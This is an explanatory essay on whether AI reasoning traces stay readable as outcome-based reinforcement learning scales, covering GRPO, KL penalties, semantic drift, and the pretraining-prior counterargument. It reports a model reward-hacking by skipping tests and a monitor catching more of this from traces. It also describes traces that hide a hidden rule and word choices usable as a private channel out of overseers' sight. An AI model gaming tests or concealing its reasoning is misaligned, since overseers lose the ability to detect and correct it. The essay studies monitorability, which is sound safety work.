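# Whether AI reasoning stays readable as outcome-based reinforcement learning scales

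## Outcome rewards, reasoning traces and what is in dispute

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. On a competition algebra problem, it may write several thousand words of attempts, checks and corrections before a one-line result. This working is called the reasoning trace or, in many papers, the chain of thought. In most current models the trace looks like ordinary English or another human language, and a patient reader can follow much of it.

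Developers train reasoning models largely by outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct final answer and leaves the reasoning trace ungraded, so it does nothing directly to keep the trace readable. As developers do more of this training, often while also pushing models to use fewer words, traces might move away from readable language, or the habits a model learned from human text might keep them readable. Researchers disagree about which to expect. The answer matters because people and automated monitors read traces to catch models misbehaving.

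### From predicting text to earning rewards

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model produces both its reasoning trace and its answer this way, and each token becomes part of the input for all later ones.

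Training usually has four stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and the tendencies it acquires there are its pretraining prior. Midtraining continues this on a smaller, selected body of text, which may include reasoning traces from earlier models. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses token by token. In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model writes its own responses, and the score on each one determines how the model's probabilities change.

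For readability, what separates the last two stages is the treatment of the trace. Fine-tuning on worked examples supplies a target for every token, so an odd word in the trace counts as an error. Outcome-based reinforcement learning has no such target. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write the simplest version as a reward of 1 if the submitted answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. For a problem *x* with correct answer *y*, the model's expected reward is then its total probability of reaching *y* by way of any trace *z*:

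$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

The sum runs over all possible traces. A garbled trace that reliably leads to the right answer adds as much to the sum as an equally probable lucid one.

Real pipelines are more complicated than four stages in sequence. The Chinese company DeepSeek alternated two rounds of fine-tuning with two of reinforcement learning to build its model R1. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of the model, points out that the second round of fine-tuning started again from the base model. Pretraining text is also no longer purely human. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) say in *DeepSeek-R1* that the web pages used to pretrain their base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, included a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models.

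### One step of group-based policy optimisation

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). "Policy" means the model, viewed as a rule for choosing tokens. The settings below are those Guo and colleagues give for R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1.

At the start of each training step, the current model samples a group of responses to each problem, each with its own trace and answer. For R1-Zero, each step covered 32 problems, with 16 responses per problem.

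A program then scores every response. For mathematics problems it compares the final answer with the known one, and for programming problems it runs the code against test cases. R1-Zero also received a format score for putting its reasoning between designated tags, but the content of the reasoning was not scored.

Next the algorithm turns scores into advantages, which express how much better or worse a response did than the rest of its group. With *G* responses and scores *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of response *i* is

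$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 responses have the correct format. The format score is the same for everyone, so it drops out. The mean accuracy score is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, which gives each correct response an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, no response stands out and the problem teaches the model nothing in that step.

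Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model to make responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. It caps how much a single update can improve the training objective by changing a response's probability. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so raising it pushes up on every token, including false starts and stray words as much as the step that solved the problem. A word that doesn't affect success will appear about equally often in good and bad responses, so over many samples the pushes on it should roughly cancel. They won't cancel exactly, and the outcome score does nothing to restore the word's usual frequency or meaning.

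### KL divergence, and the leash in GRPO

One term in GRPO penalizes change of any kind, in proportion to the KL divergence between the model in training and a reference copy. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two distributions give each outcome, averaged using the first distribution's probabilities as weights.

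$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence of *P* from *Q* is zero when the distributions match, and it grows without limit as the probability *Q* gives to something *P* produces often approaches zero. If, at some point in a trace, *P* gives "so" and "hence" a probability of 0.5 each and *Q* gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence of *P* from *Q* is about 0.51, using natural logarithms. The divergence of *Q* from *P* is about 0.37, so the order matters. Sullivan and Koller define a model's language drift as this divergence averaged over prompts, with an idealised distribution of human language as *P* and the model as *Q*.

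The KL penalty constrained R1-Zero only weakly during training. DeepSeek set the penalty's weight at 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, or about 25 times over the 10,400-step run. The penalty could slow change within each stretch of 400 steps, but it could not hold the finished model to the language of the base model.

### What DeepSeek reported in January 2025

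DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from its base model by reinforcement learning alone, without supervised fine-tuning, because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces grew much longer. Guo and colleagues reported that the traces were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, the company first fine-tuned on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, including R1-Zero traces that human annotators had corrected. It then added a language-consistency reward to the outcome score. This reward was the proportion of words in the trace that were in the target language. The team tested it by training a smaller model with and without it. Consistency held steady with the reward but gradually deteriorated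 during training without it. The reward left mathematics scores comparable and slightly lowered coding scores.

This episode comes up constantly in the dispute, but it gives limited support to either side. The reward measured the share of words in one language, which is a narrow proxy for readability, since English gibberish would score a perfect 1. The measured drop in performance comes from one 7-billion-parameter model. The finished R1 beat R1-Zero on the AIME, 79.8% to 77.9%, but it had so much other training by then that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of readability on performance. The fix was also incomplete. When DeepSeek gathered traces from the partly trained R1 for its next round of fine-tuning, it discarded those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, because the output was still "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read".

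Language mixing is also an ambiguous symptom. Sullivan and Koller note that bilingual people do it too, and they leave open how far it counts as drift. DeepSeek attributed it to a base model trained mostly on Chinese and English text. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) followed up with a systematic multilingual study of GRPO and found that traces revert during training to whichever language dominated pretraining. That is bad for users who write in a language with little training data. But someone who expects reinforcement learning to carry traces out of human language altogether would not have predicted a shift towards the human language the model had seen most.

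### Why anyone reads the traces

The case for reading traces starts from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models. Within one pass through the network, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper by 41 researchers from AI companies, institutes and universities, argues that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the written tokens, which act as working memory. If a dangerous act takes long planning, some of that planning has to appear in the trace, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand it.

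*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, gives direct evidence that reading a model's reasoning trace helps a monitor catch cheating. One of OpenAI's frontier models, while being trained on programming tasks, had found two ways to cheat: ending the program before all the tests had run, and raising an error that caused tests to be skipped. GPT-4o, a weaker model used as the monitor, caught 60% of these cheats when it saw only the actions and final outputs. It caught 95% when it also saw the trace, with a slightly higher share of false alarms. The traces in that experiment were plain enough to contain sentences about fudging a function, so the result doesn't show how well a monitor would do with traces that had drifted away from readable language.

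This section distinguishes three properties. Readability is how well a reader other than the model can follow a reasoning trace. Coverage is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer is written down. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect the model's behaviour from everything visible, including the trace. A fluent trace that omits the incriminating step is readable but nearly useless to a monitor. Most of the dispute is about readability, but people care about it mainly because it supports monitorability. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that technical and commercial pressures could eliminate this way of observing models' reasoning.

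### Three positions and four claims

The erosion view is that outcome-based reinforcement learning makes traces harder to read by default, unless developers do something, deliberately or not, that keeps them readable. The pretraining view is that models reason in the language they learned from people, and even their oddest shorthand is mostly human shorthand. The training-details view is that success at current tasks does not strongly favour readable or unreadable traces, so the result depends on where reinforcement learning starts and how developers run it. The last two views are compatible, and some people hold both. Korbak and colleagues credit pretraining with a strong prior towards natural language, but also warn that scaling up reinforcement learning could erode legibility.

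Much of the argument goes wrong because "unreadable" can mean several different things. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of a GPT-5 reasoning trace from an evaluation by the research group METR. One line, "Now final code steps", is terse but clear. Another, "Ear illusions", could be private vocabulary or noise, and the fragment alone isn't enough to tell which.

Compression means expressing the same reasoning in fewer tokens by dropping words, abbreviating or leaving out steps. All three camps accept that it happens. People who hold the erosion view expect it wherever developers use length penalties, which lower the reward for long traces. Those who hold the pretraining view compare it to the clipped notes someone makes when working quickly on scrap paper, and doubt that it leads to anything stranger.

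The main dispute is over semantic drift, a gradual change in what words mean while the words themselves stay familiar. On the erosion view, outcome-based training produces drift unless something counteracts it, and drift is a worse problem than compression because the reader may not notice it. On the pretraining view, some ordinary words may take on narrower technical senses, but little drift is expected beyond that. On the training-details view, drift is possible, but there is little evidence that it is the default. Sullivan and Koller describe a one-billion-parameter model, trained by outcome rewards on school arithmetic, that wrote about the cost of a dog where the problem concerned the cost of grooming it. They read this as a shift in what the phrase refers to, but it could also be a plain mistake, and a single example is not enough to tell which.

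Degenerate repetition, in which a model loops words or phrases that appear to serve no purpose, is the easiest to spot. The standard example is OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. Nobody in the main exchange defends the loops as useful reasoning or claims that they are the natural end point of outcome-based training. On the erosion side, the leading explanation for o3's loops is the safety training that followed its reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Sceptics tend to call the loops a defect that better training would remove. Sullivan and Koller exclude similar behaviour from their analysis, such as a model repeating one token to score well with a sentiment classifier.

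Software agents that start with no language can invent one. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2018 experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel in which simple networks, trained from scratch towards shared goals, developed a code whose symbols combined somewhat as words do. A pretrained model already has a human language, and nobody in the main exchange argues that it will build another from nothing. Sceptics have still spent a good deal of effort refuting that idea. Their opponents fairly answer that this doesn't rule out semantic drift, in which a model's reasoning can consist entirely of English words but use them in ways other readers can't understand.

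## The case that readability erodes by default

Some researchers expect traces to become harder to read because outcome-based training rewards correct answers, not readable reasoning. The most persistent defender of this view is Bronson Schoen, who has argued for it in long public exchanges with sceptics. He works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Korbak and colleagues gave a more cautious version of the argument in July 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reached a related conclusion in May 2026.

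### A text with no outside reader

Korbak and colleagues point out that before reasoning models, nearly all the training pressure on a language model came from text that people had written or judged. Even reinforcement learning favoured responses that human raters preferred, so garbled ones would have done badly. Outcome-based reinforcement learning on mathematics or code needs no human judge. Korbak and colleagues warn that this kind of training might stop encouraging legible reasoning, especially if developers put much more computing power into it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) argues more strongly that once outcome rewards supply most of the pressure, nothing in the training signal rewards legibility.

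Words in human languages keep fairly stable meanings because speakers need other people to understand them. Someone who starts saying "Tuesday" for Wednesday will miss appointments, and friends will complain. Without that correction, usage drifts. Communities that lose touch with one another develop separate dialects and eventually separate languages. Schoen mentions this divergence and people's private notes, though only as weak support for the claim that readability erodes by default.

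A reasoning trace's one reader is the model that writes it, so every training update changes the writing and the reading together. Suppose a model begins to write "verified" where it has accepted a result without checking it. As long as its later steps interpret the word that way, its answers don't get worse and its score doesn't fall, but a person reading the trace would believe the model had checked. If this happened to enough words over a long training run, the trace could look like ordinary English and still mislead anyone who read it that way. Sullivan and Koller have since tried to formalize this claim mathematically.

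Korbak and colleagues make a weaker claim. They cite experiments from 2020 and 2022 in which outcome rewards could pull language models away from legible English, but they also say that humans can, by default, understand the traces of current models. Schoen uses "default" differently, to mean where outcome-based training leads if developers take no countermeasures. Both claims could be true of the same model at different points in its training.

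### How a useless word can spread

GRPO, the algorithm that scores each response against others to the same problem, can reward a word that did not help produce the answer. If four traces in a group of eight reach the correct answer, the mean score and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct trace gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If a stray word such as "lantern" appears in three of the correct traces and one of the wrong ones, three traces push its probability up and one pushes it down, for a net push of +2.

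This is common. If a word appears at random in four of the eight traces, it has about a 51% chance of being split evenly between correct and wrong ones. It has about a 23% chance of appearing in three correct traces and one wrong one, and the same chance of the reverse. In the remaining 3% or so of cases, all four appearances fall on the same side. So in almost half of such groups, training raises or lowers the probability of a word that has no bearing on the answer.

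*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has a formula, inspired by population genetics, for how much a behaviour gains from each batch of training:

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot f \cdot \bar{A}$$

Here *f* is the share of responses that contain the behaviour, *Ā* is the average advantage of those responses, and κη is a single constant for the training recipe. Δθ is the change in the behaviour's weight on a logarithmic scale. For "lantern", *f* is 0.5 and *Ā* is (3 − 1)/4, also 0.5, so Δθ is 0.25κη.

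The pushes up and down on a useless word cancel on average, but their total still wanders, because a random walk's typical distance from its start grows with the square root of the number of steps. If "lantern" kept appearing in four traces out of eight, its net push would typically be about 15 units, up or down, after 100 groups and about 150 after 10,000. A useful word that came out three to one ahead in every group would collect 20,000 units over the same 10,000 groups. Chance can change wording, but its effect is much weaker than that of real usefulness, and it is weaker still for rarer words.

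If a habit spreads to all eight traces, their advantages sum to zero, so there is no net push for or against it. Outcome-based training then won't remove the habit, even if it is pointless, because there are no traces without it for comparison.

Meta's researchers described a related pattern in a model they trained to write code. Gibberish in the traces usually earned lower rewards and declined early in reinforcement learning, but it could increase later, when training reinforced some gibberish traces that had succeeded. The erosion view would predict the later rise. The early decline is harder to reconcile with that view, because gibberish made correct answers less likely at that stage, so rewarding correct answers also reduced gibberish.

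### Vestigial reasoning

Caleb Biddulph, in *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025), compares leftover patterns of reasoning to vestigial organs. On his account, reinforcement learning samples attempts and makes whatever appeared in the successful ones more likely. A pattern of reasoning can therefore become entrenched because it once coincided with high reward, whether or not it ever helped. He advises readers of a trace to ask why similar traces correlated with reward during training, rather than assume that each part helps the model reach its answer.

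Biddulph's main example is a loan-approval task that Andy Arditi and colleagues used, as Farquhar and colleagues had before them. The model was rewarded for following a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. It learned the rule but often didn't mention it, and filled its traces with irrelevant considerations. At Biddulph's suggestion, Arditi then made the trained model answer without a trace. Agreement with the hidden rule fell from 99.5% to 73.6%, or to 81.3% when the prompt no longer asked for reasoning. Biddulph concludes that the model could mostly do the task without its trace, and he attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. That may be right, but a drop of 18 to 26 points could also mean that the trace helped the model apply the rule.

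A second result from the same task supports him more directly. When the hidden rule was to approve applicants with positive net income, reasoning about income in the trace tended to lead to the right decision, because the model already treated income as a good sign. When the rule was reversed, the same reasoning tended to lead to the wrong decision. Across a range of such rules, training tended to increase mentions of the relevant attribute where using it had initially gone with correct answers, and to reduce them where it had gone with wrong ones. So in the reversed case, the model learned to follow a rule about income while writing about other things.

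The loan traces show that text can survive training even if it contributes little to the model's answer, which is a problem for anyone who treats a trace as an explanation. But the traces were fluent English, so they don't show text becoming hard to read. The step to unreadable traces is an inference that if irrelevant remarks about a master's degree can survive training, odd words can too.

A reader of Biddulph's post doubted that vestigial reasoning would persist in purely outcome-based training with a penalty on long traces. Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably remove it, but warned that the model might then learn to hide more reasoning in fewer tokens. A length penalty therefore discourages useless padding but encourages compression, so one training run is unlikely to produce both at full strength.

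### What Schoen predicts

Schoen expects outcome-based reinforcement learning to produce at least semantic drift unless developers take specific countermeasures. He also expects compression wherever developers penalise length, which he believes they all do in some form. He considers drift the harder problem for a human reader. He compares the result to notes that a person types on a phone for their own use, in a shorthand that has evolved over time and that probably nobody else could read.

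He does not predict an alien language or think drift is inevitable, and he blames o3's repetitive loops almost entirely on later safety training. He thinks cheap remedies probably exist and would reduce performance only slightly, but he doubts that AI companies are disciplined enough to apply them. He is also unsure whether a trace tidied up this way would still reflect the model's actual reasoning.

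His main evidence is o3, where the use of some terms changed during capabilities training, before any safety training. He gives little weight to the readable traces of other companies' models, because training signals may have influenced the content or style of those traces, whether or not the developers intended it. Critics reply that this makes the prediction very hard to test, since he can count an unreadable trace as confirmation and attribute a readable one to a countermeasure that nobody outside the company can see.

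The critics have a point about commercial models whose training histories are secret. But an experiment with every stage of training documented could disprove the prediction. Schoen would be wrong about the default if a model went through long outcome-based training with no pressure on its reasoning traces, including none inherited from earlier models' text, and its words kept their original meanings.

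### Readable text as a lucky accident

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues raise a similar concern in *Loss of Oversight*, the UK AI Security Institute's May 2026 report, which surveys the whole field of AI oversight. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit groups and universities. They argue that people can oversee today's models partly because those models happen to have convenient properties, such as reasoning in text that humans can read, and that nothing guarantees these properties will last. They expect many of them to degrade as developers scale up training, give models more autonomy and adopt new designs.

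It identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could weaken. In the summary, Taylor concedes that any single one is uncertain and rests the conclusion on all of them together. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a companion article, adds that nobody routinely tracks many of the relevant properties, so some of the loss could go unnoticed. Semantic drift would be especially easy to miss, since the words would look the same as before.

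The report supports the indifference argument only indirectly, though. One of the changes it treats as most serious is a move to models that reason in their internal states instead of in text, which would remove the trace rather than make its words drift. The experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) is similarly broad. It reports recent evidence that the ability to understand frontier models through their traces is weakening, but the threats it counts include unfaithful reasoning, encoded reasoning and reasoning done without a trace, as well as illegible text. A reader could accept both documents and still doubt that outcome rewards change what English words mean in a trace.

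### Permission to drift and a reason to drift

The indifference argument is incomplete, because a reward that doesn't depend on wording allows the wording to change but doesn't push it to change. Reinforcement learning starts from a model that already writes English. If every wording that reaches the right answer scores the same, the simplest forecast is that the model will keep writing much as it did before.

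Defenders of the erosion view can reply that long optimisation usually changes whatever the reward does not constrain. Training adjusts parameters to raise the score, and many of the parameters involved in solving equations also affect word choice, so wording can shift as a side effect of changes that the reward favours.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give this reply a precise form. They show that the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average level of a trait changes between generations, also describes reinforcement learning. For any trait that an observer can score from the text alone, such as the presence of a particular word, the change in its average level *T* over one training step is

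$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where *s* is the amount of the trait in a response and ω is the factor by which the training step multiplied that response's probability. The reward doesn't have to mention the trait. If responses that contain it become more probable on average than those that don't, the trait spreads.

The team tested the equation on a model with half a billion parameters, which answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on correctness. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test after only 100 updates. This does not show a useless habit spreading by luck, because with four options, a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing, so a model that was weak at arithmetic gained by following it. If a stray word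 has no link to success, its covariance with reward averages out to zero, and only the weak random walk can make it more common.

The reply therefore depends on three assumptions. The wording of the reasoning must be almost unconstrained, even though the same network still has to understand people's questions and usually write answers they can read. The small shifts in wording must accumulate over a real training run instead of cancelling out. They must also make the reasoning less readable. The last assumption is somewhat plausible, because there are far more ways to use a word idiosyncratically than to use it as everyone else does, so an undirected change will more often make the text harder to read than easier.

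But whether hitchhiking makes a trait more or less common depends on how the trait correlates with response quality. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, Soubki and colleagues kept the reward the same and varied only this correlation and how common the trait was at the start. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If a model reasons better in the language it learned from people, clear traces will succeed more often and readability will hitchhike. Meta's early decline in gibberish looks like an example.

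Researchers are beginning to measure such pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a formal framework for working out which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Applying it to a model's use of particular words could show whether training pushes their meanings away from ordinary usage or keeps them close to it. The indifference argument can't settle that question, because it establishes only that the reward doesn't depend on how the reasoning is worded.

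## The case that pretraining keeps reasoning readable

Before reinforcement learning, a model writes much as people do. On the pretraining view, this explains most of what later looks strange in reasoning traces. The most detailed evidence comes from *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, a 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. The essay disputes a common prediction that, as problems get harder, models will drift into a new language that lets them think better and in fewer tokens. 1a3orn looked for early signs of such a language in real traces and found plenty of odd text, but concluded that people had already written in the same odd ways.

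### Selecting from what people already write

Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses a model produces, and at first the model draws them from probabilities it learned largely from human text. Much of that text is unpolished, such as forum posts, chat logs and the notes people make while working something out. A reward for brevity can therefore make a hurried human style more common without creating a new way of writing.

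DeepSeek's report on a later model, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), describes a setting that strengthens this effect. During training, the company used top-p sampling, which ranks next tokens by probability, keeps the likeliest ones until they add up to a set share, and discards the rest. With a share of 95%, a nonsense token with a probability of 0.01% would almost never survive the cut, so it would almost never appear in a successful trace and be rewarded. DeepSeek found that applying the same cut when updating the model helped keep the language of its traces consistent. The cut would not stop a familiar word such as "verified" from changing its meaning, though, because the word would still be likely.

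This account makes a testable prediction. Shorthand that a model invented to save tokens should save tokens, while shorthand it copied from people should keep features that are convenient for people, even where they don't help the model.

### Animal puzzles and clipped sentences

1a3orn tested this on DeepSeek V3.2. On reasoning tasks, DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct outcomes and consistent language, and penalized it for length. DeepSeek used more than a tenth as much computing power for post-training as for pretraining, so the model went through a lot of this reinforcement learning. V3.2 is therefore a reasonable place to look for a private language, if such training produces one quickly.

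In the puzzles, the model had to work out the order of several events, each named after an animal. For example, the clues might be that Dog comes before Fish and at least two places after Bird. A program can generate an unlimited number of these puzzles, so the model has almost certainly not seen any particular one. As a drawback, 1a3orn notes that the puzzles are closed problems that call for a narrow set of reasoning tools.

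Near the start of a trace, V3.2 wrote mostly complete sentences, with an occasional missing verb. Much later in the same trace, it dropped verbs and spaces and wrote in short, informal fragments. 1a3orn used two measures of the change and called them crude. The share of words that were forms of "to be", such as "is", "are" and "been", fell as the trace went on, whether the sampling was more or less random. The share of punctuation marks with no space after them rose, as the model began to write lists like "1,2,3,4". Chinese words occasionally appeared in the English, despite the language-consistency reward. One was 至少 ("at least"), which made sense in context.

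These changes all happened between the beginning and end of single traces. The measures don't compare V3.2 with its base model or with earlier stages of its training, so they don't show how much of its style reinforcement learning produced. They are also compatible with the erosion view, because a model under a length penalty writes more and more tersely, and that terse style could be interpreted as the first stage of a new language. 1a3orn answers this by examining the shorthand more closely.

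### What the abbreviations cost

In one trace, V3.2 listed short names for the animals and then used them in its reasoning. 1a3orn ran some of the names through a tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

| Full name | Tokens | Short name | Tokens | Saved per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 | −1 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 | −1 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 | 0 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 | 0 |

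For any scheme of this kind, the total saving is

$$S = \sum_w n_w\,(f_w - a_w) - c$$

where *n* is the number of times the model uses name *w*, *f* and *a* are the token counts of its full and short forms, and *c* is the cost of writing out the list. Long abbreviation lists usually pay for themselves through repeated use. This one can't, because no term in the sum is positive. Ten uses of each name would lose 20 tokens, plus the cost of the list.

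Tokenizers can split the same letters differently depending on the surrounding text, so 1a3orn also checked a whole passage from later in V3.2's reasoning. The passage took 92 tokens as V3.2 wrote it and 89 with the abbreviated words spelled out and nothing else changed, so the shorthand made it about 3% longer.

Writing "Fs" for "Fish" saves a person half the letters, but it saves V3.2 nothing, because its output is measured in tokens and "Fish" is already a single token. A process that searched for ways to use fewer tokens would therefore have left the common animal names alone. Imitating people's notes would still produce these abbreviations, because people shorten such words to save letters.

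The argument is good, but it covers only the abbreviations. 1a3orn's full-word version spelled them out without restoring the missing verbs. Dropping "is" from a sentence normally saves a token, so the length penalty may well have encouraged V3.2 to omit verbs. The counts are therefore evidence against the idea that V3.2 developed its abbreviations because they saved tokens, but they don't rule out compression in general.

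The abbreviations could also be a result of luck. The loan-approval experiment that Biddulph discussed showed that text can survive training without contributing much to the answer, and a useless abbreviation could survive the same way. One reader made that comparison in the discussion of 1a3orn's essay and thought the two arguments supported each other. But the form of the abbreviations favours imitation over chance, because each one keeps the first letter and drops the vowel, as people's abbreviations often do. Chance might preserve such a habit once a model had it, but is unlikely to have produced it.

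### A typing error in a model that doesn't type

The origin of the Chinese words is also unclear. The model may be starting to form a creole, combining pieces of both languages to express something it couldn't express in either. Or it may be imitating bilingual people who were thinking quickly and wrote whichever word came first.

Most of the Chinese fits its context, but 1a3orn found a clue in a few strings that make no sense as written and sound exactly like phrases that would. One example, which another user had pointed out, is 也不知到, a misspelling of 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The final characters, 到 and 道, have different meanings but are both pronounced *dào*.

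Many people type Chinese using pinyin, spelling out the sound in Latin letters and then choosing from the matching characters the software offers. Someone in a hurry can easily pick the wrong *dào*. A language model chooses written tokens directly, without that step, so the simplest explanation is that the model learned the error from text in which people had made it. If it had developed a new language to solve problems more efficiently, there would be no reason for that language to contain pinyin typing errors.

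This is the neatest piece of evidence in the essay, though it consists of a few examples. It shows where a phrase came from, but not what training might do to the phrase later. The phrase could stay in use while its meaning changes, as happened with some French words in English.

The same reasoning weakens a popular argument for the other side. When DeepSeek rewarded a small model for keeping its traces in one language, the model's coding scores fell slightly. Some readers infer that mixing languages helped the model reason in ways that plain English could not. 1a3orn replies that a model could have copied a bilingual mathematician's notes word for word and still lost reward for mixing languages. Training that model to stop might lower its performance somewhat, even though it had not invented the mixed language itself.

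### Notations, languages and spare room in English

1a3orn argues more generally that inventing a new language is almost never the best way for people to solve a hard problem. Lojban, which was designed to be less ambiguous than ordinary languages, has played no part in important scientific discoveries. Calculus did need new symbols, but mathematicians added them to the languages they already spoke. 1a3orn expects models to do the same, and V3.2's list of animal abbreviations looks like a small, unhelpful example. V3.2 wrote down what each abbreviation stood for, so anyone who had read the list could follow the rest.

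Readers of the essay had two good replies. One was that people do invent languages for problems that aren't about communication, such as programming languages and formal logics. Whether these are languages or notations is partly a matter of definition, but either way, someone who doesn't know them can't read them. The other was that a reasoning trace has no outside reader to keep its language shareable, so human history is a weaker guide to what models will do than 1a3orn's examples suggest.

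The argument that English has room for denser reasoning depends less on the analogy. 1a3orn points to the essays of George Orwell, the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot and the blogger Gwern, which pack far more into a sentence than a typical reasoning trace does and remain intelligible. If English can be that dense, a model under pressure to be brief can condense its reasoning a great deal before it has any reason to stop using English. 1a3orn does expect traces to become denser as models improve.

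Independent work supports the claim that reasoning traces use many tokens to convey little information. Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026), in *Shorthand for Thought*, found that reasoning tokens fall into two groups: recurring phrases that hold the reasoning together, which are easy to predict, and material specific to the problem, which is harder to predict. In information theory, a more predictable token carries less information. A token with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so one that was 99% certain carries about 0.014 bits and one that had a 1 in 8 chance carries 3. A model could therefore shorten the stock phrases in a trace without touching the part about the problem. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Draft*, note that people tend to reason with brief drafts or shorthand notes, while reasoning models write at length. Models could cut a good deal from their traces before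 they were terser than those notes.

Spare room removes one reason for a model to stop reasoning in English, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will keep doing so. A reader made this point in a comment on 1a3orn's *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025). A model can describe a plan as firm, robust, sound, reliable, reasonable, accurate, clear or smart. If it treats these eight words as interchangeable to a human reader, its choice among them can carry 3 bits of private information. A few such choices per sentence would create a useful hidden channel.

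1a3orn answered that the choice of word already carries information that any competent English reader can understand. For example, a plan can be reasonable without being robust. A model that has learned these differences has little to gain from a second code that ignores them. 1a3orn also cited research suggesting that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens patterns a model already has, and other work in which models struggled to reason in hidden codes even when researchers tried to teach them to. In *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, a small experiment with a weak model, rewarding reasoning that was both unreadable and useful produced none once a stricter check kept the model from cheating.

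1a3orn added from experience that thoughts that make sense only in private terms usually turn out to be unclear, and often wrong. That is true of many people, but less clearly true of a network whose internal states were never in English. 1a3orn presented these points as rules of thumb that evidence could overturn.

### Whether costly oddities disappear

None of this explains the strangest traces, such as the repetitive loops of OpenAI's o3. 1a3orn doesn't claim that people write notes like these, but argues that such language is worse than English for solving problems. Companies therefore have a reason to discourage it, since they pay for every token, and a sound training procedure should make it less likely, since it lowers the probability of whatever makes answers worse.

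The arithmetic of group-based training supports this when a habit greatly reduces accuracy. Suppose an odd habit appears in four of every eight traces and lowers the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 50%. Each trace with the habit then has an average advantage of about −0.1, which adds up to about −0.4 per group and −40 after 100 groups. Over those 100 groups, chance alone would typically move the total for a harmless word by about 15, so the habit should already be declining. If the habit lowers accuracy by only one percentage point, its total after 100 groups is about −4, which random variation can easily hide. After 10,000 groups it is about −400, against a typical random movement of 150. Training should eventually remove mildly harmful habits, but it may take a long time.

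The evidence from OpenAI's models is mixed. 1a3orn first suggested that newer models write this way less, or not at all. Other participants replied that published fragments from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max look much like o3's. They also cited OpenAI's documentation for a later coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. In it, Apollo Research found that 0.55% of reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words were often sensible substitutes for English ones, which fits the pretraining view, but they were more frequent where the reasoning had broken down into loops. The more than thirtyfold increase would be surprising if oddities were steadily fading. 1a3orn called this good evidence and suggested that the later models had probably trained on o3's traces.

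1a3orn had also supposed that the published o3 excerpts were rare cases picked for their strangeness, but withdrew that claim after seeing how often the unusual words occurred. 1a3orn still thought o3's loops were a fixable defect and expected the fix to improve performance too. Schoen rightly objected that "this happens" and "this looks fixable" are separate claims. A defect that better training could remove will persist until a company adopts that training.

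### Shorthand that only its writer can follow

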